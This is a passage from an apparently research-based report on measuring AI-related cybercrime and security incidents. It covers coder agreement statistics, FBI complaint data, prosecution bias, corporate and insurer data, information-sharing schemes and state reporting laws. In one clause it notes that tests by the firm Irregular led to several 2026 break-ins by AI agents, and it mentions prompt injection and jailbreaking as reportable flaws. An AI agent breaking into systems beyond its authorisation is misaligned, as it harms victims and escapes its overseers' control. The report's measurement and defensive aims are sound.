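Suppose two coders read 100 news reports and each marks 20 as incidents. If they marked reports at random, they would agree on 68% of them on average (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). If they actually agree on 88%, kappa is (0.88 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.63. Now suppose each marks only five reports and two of those are the same, so they agree on 94 of the 100. Random marking would give 90.5% agreement, so kappa falls to about 0.37, even though the raw agreement is higher.

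Mengesha and colleagues used kappa to measure agreement between the language model in their search tool, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and human raters. Three people judged records about injuries or damage involving self-driving cars, and four judged records about chatbots. They decided whether each record had the right subject and the right harmful event. A full match required both. The table gives average kappa values.

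| Judgement | Cars: two people | Cars: model and person | Chatbots: two people | Chatbots: model and person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right subject | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Right event | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Full match | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On full matches, the model agreed with people somewhat better than the people agreed with each other. This is encouraging for screening thousands of records cheaply, but Mengesha and colleagues call the test a sanity check. It had only three to six pairs of people per topic, and they ran one model once. They also suspect that one model-person pair may have reached a perfect 1.0 because the rater had seen the model's labels.

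The human figures may be the more useful part for compilers. Even with a precise question, people's average agreement on a full match was only 0.56 for cars. Agreement on cyber records could well be lower, because it is usually easier to establish whether a car crashed than whether a criminal used AI. Neither topic in this test was a cyberattack, so the results can't confirm this.

Bieringer and colleagues had three members of their own team label incidents from existing databases. They report that the labels were mostly consistent but give no kappa statistic. The three disagreed about the type of harm and about whether an incident could affect other systems. Two of them had much less background in types of harm than the third, and training and written guidelines could fix that disagreement. Deciding whether an incident could affect other systems takes a technical judgement that experts have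 no standard way of making.

Lambros and Wilson tried a different check on their OWASP corpus. They took 46 incidents involving AI agents that another OWASP group had collected and classified them with the same 20 risk categories. Their labels matched 26% of the group's. This figure measures agreement on labels, not how many incidents the two collections share, and it can't be compared with kappa because it doesn't correct for chance. If the 20 categories were equally common, random labels would match about 5% of the time, so 26% is better than guessing, but most labels still differed.

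Some of that disagreement probably comes from overlapping categories. Lambros and Wilson point out that a political deepfake could be classified as misinformation, the use of AI as a weapon, or an attack that gets past a filter through images or sound. The Arup call could also fit more than one category. Better coders can't fully solve this problem if each record must have a single label, but allowing several labels would.

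### Review, correction and versions

Review works best when the second coder hasn't seen the first one's answer. For 1,200 of the OWASP records, a reviewer read the text and chose a label before seeing how three language models had voted, then made a final decision. This guards against the reviewer simply approving the models' choice. But the 323 separate checks of whether labels were correct covered only the software-vulnerability records, not the records of harms and controversies, which are the most likely to have real victims.

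A dataset that grades evidence, as *AI Hacking Incidents* does, should have somebody review the grade as well as the facts, because the grade can change when a victim or provider speaks publicly. Other fields change too. Arup's name became public three months after the police announcement, and a judge threw out Linwei Ding's espionage convictions seven months after the jury's verdict. An editor should keep the earlier entry with its date and add the new one, so that readers can see what was known when somebody cited the record.

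Saved versions serve the same purpose for a whole database. Mengesha and colleagues ran their tool on a saved copy of the AIID, so others can repeat the analysis on that copy. It had 1,405 incidents, while the live site had 1,460 when they wrote. AIM has no bulk download, so the researchers had to export up to 100 results at a time and join the files. If the OECD later merges or relabels entries, nobody can reproduce a count taken from the live site unless the analyst kept the exports.

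### The set of 32 incidents

For *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2024, Kathrin Grosse, Lukas Bieringer and colleagues combined earlier reports of attacks on AI systems with new ones they collected themselves, for a total of 32 incidents. Contributors could stay anonymous, which removed one of the main reasons for keeping quiet, so the dataset could include events that never reached the news. But outsiders can't check an anonymous account or match it to a public case.

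Many of the 32 incidents happened because organisations had neglected ordinary security and privacy practices. For attacks aimed directly at a model, Grosse and colleagues thought that limiting access might help, but they found little research on what worked. The incidents are useful for identifying causes, but the set is too small and too selective to show how common each cause is, and people willing to describe an incident may differ from those who are not.

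When Bieringer and colleagues surveyed the available databases in June 2024, they knew of no other collection devoted to AI security incidents. The AIID then had 691 entries and ATLAS 22 case studies. Both have since more than doubled, and newer compilations such as the Orca archive and *AI Hacking Incidents* each have hundreds of records. They have added many named victims and dates. Above all, they have added attacks in which people or agents used AI against other targets, which the set of 32 was not designed to cover.

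Grosse and colleagues wanted to know why attacks on AI systems succeed and how to prevent them, and the larger datasets have added less on those questions. Public reports seldom describe a victim's access rules or the defences that failed. To learn these details for hundreds of cases, compilers would need companies' own accounts, which were one source for the 32 incidents.

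## Police and court data

Police and courts can get evidence that a company or a suspect would rather keep private. With a warrant, investigators can make an AI provider hand over a suspect's prompts, then look for the results on the suspect's laptop. Outside researchers usually see only either the provider's published summary or whatever an attacker left on an open server. Witnesses in court also testify under oath, and the other side can question them. In Beijing, prosecutors used Wang's private messages to rebut his account of the deletion.

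Most of this evidence reaches compilers late, incomplete or not at all. A jury convicted Linwei Ding more than two years after his last downloads from Google, and both sides are still appealing. US grand juries, which decide whether to bring serious federal charges, meet in secret, and a judge may seal an indictment until police have arrested the defendant. If the defendant pleads guilty, there is no trial, and much of the evidence stays in the prosecutors' files.

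### From the victim to the statistics

If a clerk at a small American company transfers $40,000 after a phone call in what sounds like her manager's voice, she may never report it. The National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025), a study that Congress requested, gives several reasons why victims don't report cybercrime. Some don't know a crime has occurred. Others tell their bank or card company, which can stop a payment, and see no point in also telling the police. Companies worry about their reputation. Victims who do go to the police may be referred to a consumer group, which may refer them back.

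Household surveys give a rough idea of how much crime goes unreported. In a supplement to the US National Crime Victimization Survey, about 14% of adults who had lost money to fraud in 2017, or one in seven, said they had told the police. The survey included fraud that didn't involve computers and took place five years before ChatGPT, so multiplying today's AI-related complaints by seven would not give the true number. It also left out companies, which are the victims in many of the cases that compilers care about most.

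If the clerk reports the call, where she reports it affects what gets recorded. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), a website where anyone can file a complaint, has a marker for AI. Local police send their data to the FBI through a different system, the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), which has no such marker. Even recording that a crime involved a computer is awkward in NIBRS. According to the American Statistical Association's *The Challenges of Measuring Cybercrime in America*, an officer can enter a ransomware attack as extortion, give "cyberspace" as the location and select "computer equipment" in a field for things the offender was suspected of using, where the other options are alcohol and drugs. Few officers seem to do this.

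An officer might not be able to tell whether AI was used, and so could not reliably record it. Unless the clerk recorded the call, there is no audio to analyse, and the caller could have been a good mimic. If police find the caller, prosecutors will probably charge fraud, which requires proof of deception but not of the software used. Police and prosecutors may therefore never investigate whether the voice was cloned, and the indictment may not mention it. Even a case that ends in conviction could be missing from all statistics on AI-enabled crime.

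### What the FBI's complaints show

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) contains 22,364 complaints marked as AI-related, with losses of $893 million. They account for 2.2% of the year's 1,008,597 complaints and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in losses. Their average loss was about $39,900, nearly twice the average for all complaints. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) notes that earlier editions had no such figures, so the data can't show a trend yet.

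The table gives some of the crime types. The percentages are calculated from the FBI's counts.

| Crime type | All complaints | AI-related complaints | AI-related share | AI-related losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million |
| Malware | 893 | 42 | 4.7% | $1.2 million |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million |
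| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million |
| Data breach | 3,963 | 60 | 1.5% | $4.3 million |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% | $10.3 million |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | 16 | 0.4% | $0 |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. The five types of crime that the FBI groups as cyber threats (ransomware, data breaches, malware, botnets and the hijacking of phone numbers) account for only 144 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints. That total mainly measures fraud, so it would be wrong to cite it as the number of AI-enabled break-ins.

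The figure for business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment, depends heavily on a few large cases. One loss the size of Arup's would have nearly doubled it. The ransomware figure of zero is probably too low, because the FBI leaves out lost business, staff time and repairs, and some victims give no amount. Complaints to the FBI's field offices are also missing.

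A complaint counts as AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)", even without evidence that a criminal used AI. For example, a complaint from a victim who put money into a website that promised profits from an "AI trading robot" would count even if there was no robot. Such complaints may partly explain why investment fraud has the highest share in the table, but the published figures don't show whether they do.

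The FBI describes email scams as "involving AI", romance scams as having a "likely AI-nexus" and investment complaints as having a "reported AI-nexus", though all three figures come from the same marker. "Reported" is the most accurate description. A compiler who copied "involving AI" into a record would claim more than the complaints support.

The FBI gives each complaint only one crime type, and the AI marker is available only after somebody has chosen that type. The crime types in the AI table should therefore add up to all 22,364 AI-related complaints, but they add up to 13,496. The remaining 40% or so, with about $95 million in losses, aren't assigned to any of the types listed. In the table of all complaints, the unassigned share is about 24%. Some complaints may lack a final crime type, but until the FBI explains the difference, the shares in the table above are best read as minimums.

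### What a victim's belief is worth

A complainant may be sure that a call was fake and still be wrong about how the caller faked it. A mother who hears what sounds like her son begging for money, and then finds him at home, knows that the voice wasn't his. It is much harder for her to judge whether the caller used voice-cloning software or relied on her panic and a bad phone line. Under the grades in *AI Hacking Incidents*, a case supported only by her belief that the voice was cloned would usually be "suspected".

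A witness's description of what she saw or heard is better evidence than her conclusion about it. The FBI describes job interviews in which the applicant's lips didn't match the voice, or a cough was audible but not visible. A poor connection can also cause this, so a recording would be better still, because a specialist could examine it.

Complainants can mention AI wrongly or fail to recognize it, and both errors affect the total. If 1% of the million people who complained to IC3 had mentioned AI wrongly, they would account for about 10,000 complaints, or 45% of the FBI's count. But victims of a well-written phishing message seldom have reason to suspect AI, which is probably why phishing has such a low share. Even if the two errors partly cancel out in the total, they could still make the breakdown by crime type misleading.

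Victims lost $632 million in investment complaints that mentioned AI and more than $8 billion in investment scams overall. The FBI says this difference demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, since scammers can use a chatbot to hold thousands of conversations at once. But the figures don't demonstrate it, because the difference could also arise if most of the scammers used no AI. Someone would need to examine complaints in which the victim didn't mention AI to find out which explanation is right.

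The FBI's AI-related share for ransomware is 0.4%, far below the 80% in MIT Sloan's withdrawn working paper. Neither figure is a good estimate. The FBI's depends on victims, who can rarely see what tools the attacker used.

### The state of US crime statistics

The US government has no reliable count of cybercrime, let alone of cybercrime that involves AI. A 2023 Government Accountability Office review, cited by the National Academies, found that at least 13 federal agencies had a stake in collecting cybercrime data, but they had no common definition of cybercrime and nobody combined their data. The National Incident-Based Reporting System doesn't fill the gap, because police agencies submit their data voluntarily (Congressional Research Service, *The National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS)*, 2025).

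Congress tried to fix this in 2022 with the *Better Cybercrime Metrics Act*. The amended text (U.S. Congress, 2023) gave the Attorney General 90 days to seek an agreement with the National Academy of Sciences on a taxonomy (an agreed set of categories). The Act also required the FBI to add a cybercrime category to NIBRS and the Bureau of Justice Statistics to add cybercrime questions to the National Crime Victimization Survey. The Act led to both the auditors' review and the National Academies' study.

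The National Academies delivered the taxonomy in 2025, with what they call a "respectful but firm push-back" against the Act's approach. They think no single source can provide an exact count. Their main proposal is a mandatory NIBRS field that marks how a crime involved computers, so that an officer could record extortion as extortion and add the marker. This is more practical than creating a separate offence for every online version of an old crime. It would also suit AI, which criminals mostly use for familiar offences such as fraud, but identifying those cases would require a separate AI marker.

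The panel was less keen on changing the victim survey. Its members didn't recommend adding cybercrime to the main questionnaire, because they weren't sure the results would justify the cost. They suggested running the existing supplements on fraud, identity theft and stalking more often. Household interviews can't measure attacks on companies, but they are one of the few ways to find out why people don't report a crime.

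Progress on the police data will be slow. Under the timetable in the FBI's *UCR Program Quarterly* (2025), the FBI releases new technical rules for NIBRS every two years and gives states about four years to adopt them. States have until 2029 to meet the rules from June 2025. If the FBI put the cybercrime field into the 2027 rules, some states might not supply the data until 2031. The plan for 2026 mentions a new category for swatting (false emergency calls that send armed police to someone's home) but none for cybercrime.

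The National Academies report that local police agencies also worry about adding crimes they can seldom solve to their statistics, because their crime rates would rise and their share of solved cases would fall. The panel suggests a special code for such cases, so that nobody blames a town's police for failing to catch a ransomware gang abroad.

Canada's national statistics agency has begun requiring police to report cybercrime using a detailed list of codes. Europol, the European Union's police agency, publishes a regular assessment of online crime that discusses how criminals use AI. The assessment describes threats and draws on investigations by national police forces. It is useful for learning about criminals' methods, but it doesn't include a count of complaints like the FBI's.

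### Who gets prosecuted

Court cases are the best-documented records in most compilations, but they are not typical, because prosecutors need a suspect they can identify and, usually, arrest. Wang and Ding were both employees who lived in the country where they worked and left traces on their employers' systems. An officer of a foreign intelligence service who copies a model from abroad is much harder to identify and may never enter a country that would arrest him. A collection of convictions will therefore overrepresent insiders compared with spies. US prosecutors do sometimes charge foreign hackers, and those indictments can be very detailed, but if the defendants never appear, no jury tests the claims.

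Prosecutors also prefer charges they can prove. Between 2018 and 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme meant to stop China from stealing American technology. According to ASBMB's *Two years of the DOJ’s China Initiative*, the lawyer Peter Toren analysed 61 of its cases and found nine professors or researchers among the defendants. Prosecutors had charged none of the nine with economic espionage, and most of them with grant fraud or making false statements to investigators.

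The academics may have been spies whom prosecutors could convict only of lesser offenses, or they may only have broken the rules on disclosing foreign income. The charges alone don't establish which is true, but the cases of some other researchers support the second explanation. The Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021) reports that the Justice Department moved to drop charges against a researcher named Guan and four others. FBI analysts had warned in internal reports that a link to the Chinese military's civilian service was weak evidence that someone was hiding a military connection, and even weaker evidence that they were passing on technology.

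The number of investigations is no better a measure. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that FBI director Christopher Wray claimed about 2,000 active investigations both during the China Initiative and after it. It calls the figure relatively meaningless and argues that investigations without convictions were at best a waste of resources. The second claim goes a little too far, since an investigation can stop a theft or end because the suspect has left the country. Still, a compiler can't count each open investigation as a theft.

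An enforcement programme with a particular target also affects which cases are in the sample. Investigators told to look for thefts that benefited China would find more of those than thefts that benefited anyone else. Researchers can use these investigators' cases to learn how some of the thefts happened, but not to estimate what share of all technology thieves had links to China. Similarly, if the US government makes AI theft a priority, prosecutions could rise even if thefts don't.

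### A database built from court records

The best model for such a compilation is the database of China Initiative cases that MIT Technology Review published in December 2021. Its three reporters started with the Justice Department's announcements, then looked up the cases in PACER, the US federal courts' online records system. The China Project's *Inside the DOJ’s China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review* reports that they also conducted numerous interviews. The database includes cases that officials had described as part of the initiative but left off its web page.

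The dataset contains 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted when it was compiled, while others were awaiting trial or out of reach abroad. Only about a quarter of the cases included a charge of economic espionage or trade-secret theft. Toren's earlier count was 61, but he published it in January 2021 and the Justice Department announced more cases afterward. The two counts may also have used different inclusion rules, since the department had never publicly defined a China Initiative case.

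Two days after the reporters, who were compiling their own list, asked the Justice Department for comment, it added some cases to the official list on its web page and removed 39 defendants. Several of the removed cases had failed in court, so anyone who compiled the list after that would have found a higher success rate for the prosecutors without knowing why. The reporters could show the difference because they had kept the earlier version.

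Press releases have a similar bias even when nobody deletes them. Prosecutors announce charges and convictions but have little reason to publicise a dismissal. The China Project mentions Anming Hu, the first academic tried under the initiative. His trial ended in a mistrial, and he was later acquitted. A database based only on the announcement of charges would still list him as an accused fraudster. The reporters avoided this by following each defendant through the court records to an outcome, which is probably the most useful part of their method for anyone recording AI cases.

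Doing the same for AI would be harder because no court labels its cases as AI-related. The China Initiative had a name and a web page, which gave the reporters a list to start from and correct. A compiler could start with press releases that mention AI, but would miss cases like the clerk's, where prosecutors alleged only that somebody deceived her.

### Ways round the gaps

Anyone can ask a US federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies may withhold records whose release could interfere with an investigation. ACLU's *Civil Rights Organizations Appeal FBI’s Refusal to Disclose Government Records* describes a joint request by two civil rights groups for records on the China Initiative. The FBI closed the request without releasing the records, and the groups appealed. A narrower request might do better, because the FBI would probably find it easier to release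 monthly counts of AI-related complaints, or its instructions to analysts for applying the marker, than files on particular suspects.

Court dockets, which list every document filed in a case, are more dependable once a compiler knows which case to look for. PACER charges by the page and lets users search for a defendant's name or a case number, but not for a word such as "deepfake" in the text of the filings. Some non-profit archives offer free copies of filings that users have already bought, and they have better search tools, but their coverage depends on what those users chose to buy. A compiler would therefore find most cases through the news and use the docket to correct the details. The compiler also has to check the docket again later because outcomes can change, as they did when Ding's espionage convictions were reversed.

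Research agreements could let a team find out how many of the 22,364 complaints describe criminals using AI and how many mention it for some other reason, which the FBI's figures don't show. With supervised access, the team could estimate both shares to within about five percentage points from a random sample of 400 complaints, and could publish the percentages without revealing anything about a victim. The team could also draw a second sample from complaints without the marker to estimate how often victims missed signs of AI. That sample would have to be much larger if such cases are rare, and many complaints won't contain enough detail to tell whether AI was used.

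As a more permanent measure, the National Academies propose a clearinghouse that would gather cybercrime data from public and private sources, compare them and set common rules for counting. They suggest examining Verizon's breach studies as a model. They name several bodies that might run the clearinghouse, including the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) and the Bureau of Justice Statistics, but do not choose one. Victims could then report a crime once, to IC3, which could pass it on to the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS).

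The FBI could improve its own tables sooner than that. It could divide the AI-related complaints by whether they rest on a recording or file, something the victim noticed, or only a belief. It could also separate out the scams that merely advertised AI, and combine the smallest groups, such as the 12 complaints about botnets, so that nobody could identify the victims.

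## Data held by companies and insurers, and the duty to report

Much of the evidence about AI-related attacks never reaches the police because companies keep it. An AI developer has the attacker's prompts, a security firm may have the malware, the victim has the server logs, and the victim's insurer knows what the attack cost. Each sees only part of the attack and has its own reasons for publishing or withholding what it knows. Laws in California and the EU require AI developers to report some incidents to the authorities, and a New York law will do so from January 2027, but little of that information will become public.

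### What AI developers publish

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft publish reports of people misusing their models. A typical report describes what a group of users asked the model to do, who the company thinks they were and how it stopped them. People who compile incident datasets depend heavily on these reports because few other public sources describe attackers' prompts.

The four companies see different parts of an attack. Anthropic and OpenAI mainly see conversations with their own models, so they may know what a user asked for without knowing whether it worked. Google and Microsoft also sell security services and run large e-mail and cloud systems, so they can sometimes match a user's prompts with malware or a break-in found elsewhere. The February 2024 announcement about five state-linked groups combined both kinds of evidence. Microsoft had been tracking the groups' attacks,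 and OpenAI closed their accounts. None of the four can see what an attacker does with an open model on his own computer, so a dataset based on their reports will undercount these cases.

Publishing a case of misuse warns other companies and reassures customers and regulators that the developer polices its products. It can also advertise a model's abilities or support a political argument, as Anthropic's reports on distillation did when the US government took up the issue. But publishing also reveals that the developer's safeguards failed for a while, which gives developers a reason to choose cases where they detected and banned a group over cases where a group used the model for a year and left.

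The developer also decides how many cases to describe. If it describes 10 cases one year and 20 the next, attackers may have become busier, or the developer may have hired more investigators. A developer could make its reports much more useful by stating how many accounts it banned for cyber misuse, how many of those reached a real victim as far as it knows, and how it chose the cases it describes. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts was a step in this direction because it covered a defined group over a fixed year.

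### Which threats security firms leave out

Security firms can see inside many victims' networks because companies pay them to watch for intruders and clean up after break-ins. They sell detailed reports to subscribers and publish a selection for free. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) argues that the free reports are mainly marketing, so firms neglect victims who cannot afford their services.

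They tested this on civil society, meaning groups such as activists, journalists and charities. They collected 700 public reports on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 from commercial firms and 71 from independent research centres such as the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, and coded how much each report focused on civil society. The shares in the table are calculated from their counts.

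| Attention to civil society | Commercial reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Main focus | 22 | 3.5% |
| Secondary focus | 30 | 4.8% |
| Passing mention | 30 | 4.8% |
| None | 547 | 87.0% |

Only eight of the 629 commercial reports tracked attacks with commercial spyware, which companies sell to governments, and two of those mentioned civil society. Meanwhile, the number of countries where Citizen Lab detected infrastructure for such spyware grew from 12 in 2012 to 51 in 2018. When commercial reports attributed an attack on civil society to a state, they named China, Russia or Iran 88% of the time. The independent centres also found attacks by governments that the commercial reports didn't mention, including those of Mexico, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia.

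Nobody knows what share of targeted attacks is aimed at civil society, so we can't tell whether the 13% of commercial reports that mention it accurately reflects the threat. Comparing them with the independent reports doesn't answer this because, as Maschmeyer and his co-authors acknowledge, the independent centres look for attacks on civil society. Deibert, one of the co-authors, also has a stake in the comparison because he founded Citizen Lab.

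Their case study of APT28, the Russian hacking group, is more convincing because it includes some data on actual targets. The security firm SecureWorks found that 36% of the targets in one of the group's 2016 phishing campaigns belonged to civil society, and Citizen Lab found 21% in another campaign. Yet only 15 of the 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, and only two gave it priority. The reports cover different campaigns, so some of the omissions may be correct, but probably not all of them are.

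According to *A tale of two cybers*, an attack is more likely to get a public report if it involves an unusual technique, a prominent victim or a notorious attacker. The study's data end before criminals had chatbots, so they don't show how firms select AI cases. If firms use the same criteria, they will write about the first malware that queries a language model but ignore routine phishing messages polished by a chatbot. They might also write less about AI as it becomes common in attacks. Many of the cases that *AI Hacking Incidents* grades as "strong" rest on security companies' judgements, so any bias in what those companies publish would carry over to that dataset.

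### Why breached companies stay silent

A breached company often has the best evidence of what happened but little to gain from sharing it. Atapour-Abarghouei and colleagues describe a conflict of interests in which police want to catch the attackers, researchers want data to prevent future attacks, and the company mostly wants its systems back without competitors, customers or shareholders finding out. Ransomware victims, their insurers and the security firms they discreetly hire often prefer to negotiate with the criminals and pay.

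Many ransomware gangs publish a victim's name and some of its stolen files to pressure it into paying. This gives compilers a list of victims that would otherwise have kept quiet, but the list probably includes too many that refused to pay and too few that paid quickly.

Companies have good reason to worry about being sued. In May 2020 criminals attacked Blackbaud, whose cloud services hold data for schools, universities and charities. Its clients became victims too, and Blackbaud faced several class actions. Companies also can't easily predict what an admission will cost them. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) notes that US courts have almost never ruled clearly on who is liable for poor security, because few cases get that far.

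Legal privilege, which lets a company withhold certain work done for its lawyers from opponents in court, also discourages sharing. A breached company often has its lawyers hire the investigators, hoping that a court will treat the investigators' report as privileged. Sending the report to a database could weaken that claim. Even a report the company keeps to itself may not be protected. In 2020 a US court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it a report on its 2019 breach, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. A lawyer might reasonably conclude that it is safer to have no detailed written report, which would leave the company with nothing to share later.

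AI developers also have trade secrets to protect. To explain how a thief reached its model weights, a developer might have to describe where it stores them, who has access and how it monitors them. Competitors and future thieves would be interested in these details. Business customers may also hesitate to trust a developer that couldn't protect its own most valuable files.

Some companies don't report attacks because they don't notice them. Musser and colleagues based their report on a July 2022 workshop with people from industry, universities, government and the law. The participants thought that many security teams lacked the machine-learning expertise to recognise an attack on a model, and perhaps also the incentive to look for one. Developers had no standard way of tracking models, datasets and their flaws, so it was hard to tell how many vulnerable systems were in use. Organisations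 that noticed an attack rarely told others. Several participants from companies and government said they would benefit from exchanging information regularly but had no trusted forum for it.

Musser and colleagues warned that the problem would probably go mostly unnoticed until long after attackers had succeeded. AI developers have since published far more about people who misuse their models, but they publish much less about attacks on the models themselves. The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's messaging system, for example, became public only because The New York Times reported it. The warning still seems reasonable for model theft and sabotage, although a forecast that attacks will go unnoticed is hard to check.

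Some AI companies also make it difficult for outsiders to report flaws. A disclosure policy tells outside researchers how to report a flaw and what they may do to find one. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors taken from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. They found no reporting channel at 96 of the vendors (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI-related flaws in their policies.

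The policies that did cover AI accepted reports about some risks far more often than others. About 90% of those that addressed model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, accepted reports about it. The share was 71% for prompt injection and only 27% for jailbreaking. Piao and his co-authors classed 46 vendors as proactive because they explained which AI reports they wanted. Another 115 accepted reports but didn't mention AI, and the remaining 103 rejected AI reports or had no reporting channel.

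These figures don't measure how often vendors hide attacks, since a vendor with an excellent reporting policy could still keep a theft secret. But a researcher who finds a company's model on a criminal forum needs to know whom to tell, and more than a third of these vendors don't make that clear. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Most of the incidents concerned harmful content, while the policies concentrated on technical flaws. Some of that difference probably arises because the database depends on journalists, who can report on a chatbot's offensive answer more easily than on a flaw in its software.

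### What insurers know

Insurers may have the best data for working out how often attacks cause losses. When a policyholder claims for a cyberattack, the insurer learns when it happened, how the attacker got in and how much it cost. It also knows how many policyholders had no loss, which public databases can't show. If an insurer covers 10,000 companies and 50 of them claim for payment fraud in a year, the claim rate is 0.5%.

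Insurers also ask applicants about their security, so they can compare companies that had a given defence with those that didn't. Atapour-Abarghouei and colleagues argue that data collected only during attacks lacks a comparison with normal conditions, and that records should include the defences in use at the time. An insurer could provide both the comparison and the record of defences. Its data would still miss companies without insurance and losses too small to claim, and its customers may be more careful than average.

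Claims data may be much less informative about AI. Like a prosecutor, a claims handler has little reason to find out whether a fraudster cloned a voice, because the policy may pay the same amount either way. An insurer that wanted to measure AI-enabled fraud would have to add the question to its forms and decide what evidence it would accept. It might do so if it planned to exclude such fraud or charge extra to cover it. A change in policy wording could then raise the number of recorded AI cases without any change in crime.

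Insurers publish some claims statistics, usually as totals or averages, because this attracts customers and encourages them to improve their security. They have less reason to release individual claims. Their customers expect confidentiality, and knowing more about losses than competitors do lets an insurer set better prices. Atapour-Abarghouei and colleagues suggest that a third party could collect such data from a whole industry, anonymise it and analyse it. They cite UK Payments, formerly APACS, which did this for payments data. They say the alternative, in which every researcher negotiates with every company, is slow and doesn't scale.

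### Confidential sharing

Several schemes let companies tell each other or the government about AI attacks without telling the public. MITRE opened one in October 2024 as part of its work on ATLAS. Anyone can submit an incident, and participating organisations receive anonymised reports. The scheme is separate from ATLAS's public case studies, so a company can warn others without agreeing to appear in them.

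AI providers, developers and users can also voluntarily send information to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with companies and other agencies. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) describes how to do this. CISA uses the Traffic Light Protocol to label documents by how widely recipients may share them. The fact sheet is labelled "clear", so anyone may share it, but a report about a recent break-in would normally have a stricter label.

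Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, in 2023. Many older industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a members' organisation that collects warnings, removes sensitive details and distributes the warnings. The White House called for an ISAC for AI in its AI Action Plan of July 2025.

MITRE, CISA and the Forum don't seem to publish regular counts of the AI incidents they receive, so outsiders can't tell how much companies use these channels. Companies do share some information. Anthropic used other companies' reports when it attributed the distillation campaigns, but those reports may not have come through a formal scheme. Each operator could publish how many incidents it received, and from how many organisations, without identifying anyone.

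### The 2026 security agenda

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) set out to rank what would most improve AI security. They interviewed senior experts, then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored the proposals for importance. Seven other experts judged how hard each proposal would be to carry out. The team combined importance, difficulty and the amount of work already under way into a cost-effectiveness score.

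Sharing information about incidents ranked second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Only 14 experts scored the proposals, so the exact ranks are not very reliable, and another 14 might have put sharing first or fifth. Still, it is one of only a few proposals in the top ten on both lists.

Gekker and colleagues argue that existing security channels don't consistently collect AI incidents, remove the sensitive details and distribute them among competing developers. One company may therefore suffer an attack that another has already dealt with. They consider the Frontier Model Forum a partial solution, with gaps in its membership, security depth and day-to-day sharing. Their main proposal is an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI, or something similar. It would need rules on who may join,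 protection for companies that report in good faith, and a way to stop members from taking information without contributing any. They also identify competition law as an obstacle, because rivals that meet to discuss security could be suspected of coordinating their business.

Gekker and colleagues also call for curated datasets of real AI incidents that cover different kinds of incident, attacker and outcome. Researchers could use these to study attacks, build tools and check whether a company's incident response plan would have worked. The datasets would need a shared set of categories, which Gekker and colleagues consider a prerequisite for nearly all the other work on sharing.

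One organisation may find it hard to serve both ISAC members and researchers. Members will share more if they trust that nothing will leave the group, while researchers need data that outsiders can examine. Gekker and colleagues suggest anonymising and combining reports, and giving some users more access than others. That could work for common attacks such as stolen passwords, but it would be much less effective for a theft of frontier weights, because so few companies have them.

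Three of the 12 authors work for Irregular, the company whose tests led to several of the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, and two of them founded it and own shares in it. Irregular also helped design the interviews and the workshop. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit from recommendations such as standards for security testing and audits of AI companies. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring agents. RAND, where several of the other authors work, had independent reviewers check whether these interests had influenced the results. The conflict matters most for the recommendation on standards for red-team testing, which ranked second in cost-effectiveness, and less for incident sharing, which the paper doesn't list among the recommendations aligned with Irregular's business.

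### What the laws require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives the deadline as 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a report has to contain only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with the developer's internal use of a model. The report has no separate field for the attacker, the method or the victims.

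The public won't see these reports because they are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may still share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information (California Legislature, 2025).

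New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in March 2026, it resembles SB 53 in most respects, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* lists the same four items for a report. The main difference is the deadline. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that developers will have 72 hours to report, a fifth of the time California allows. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

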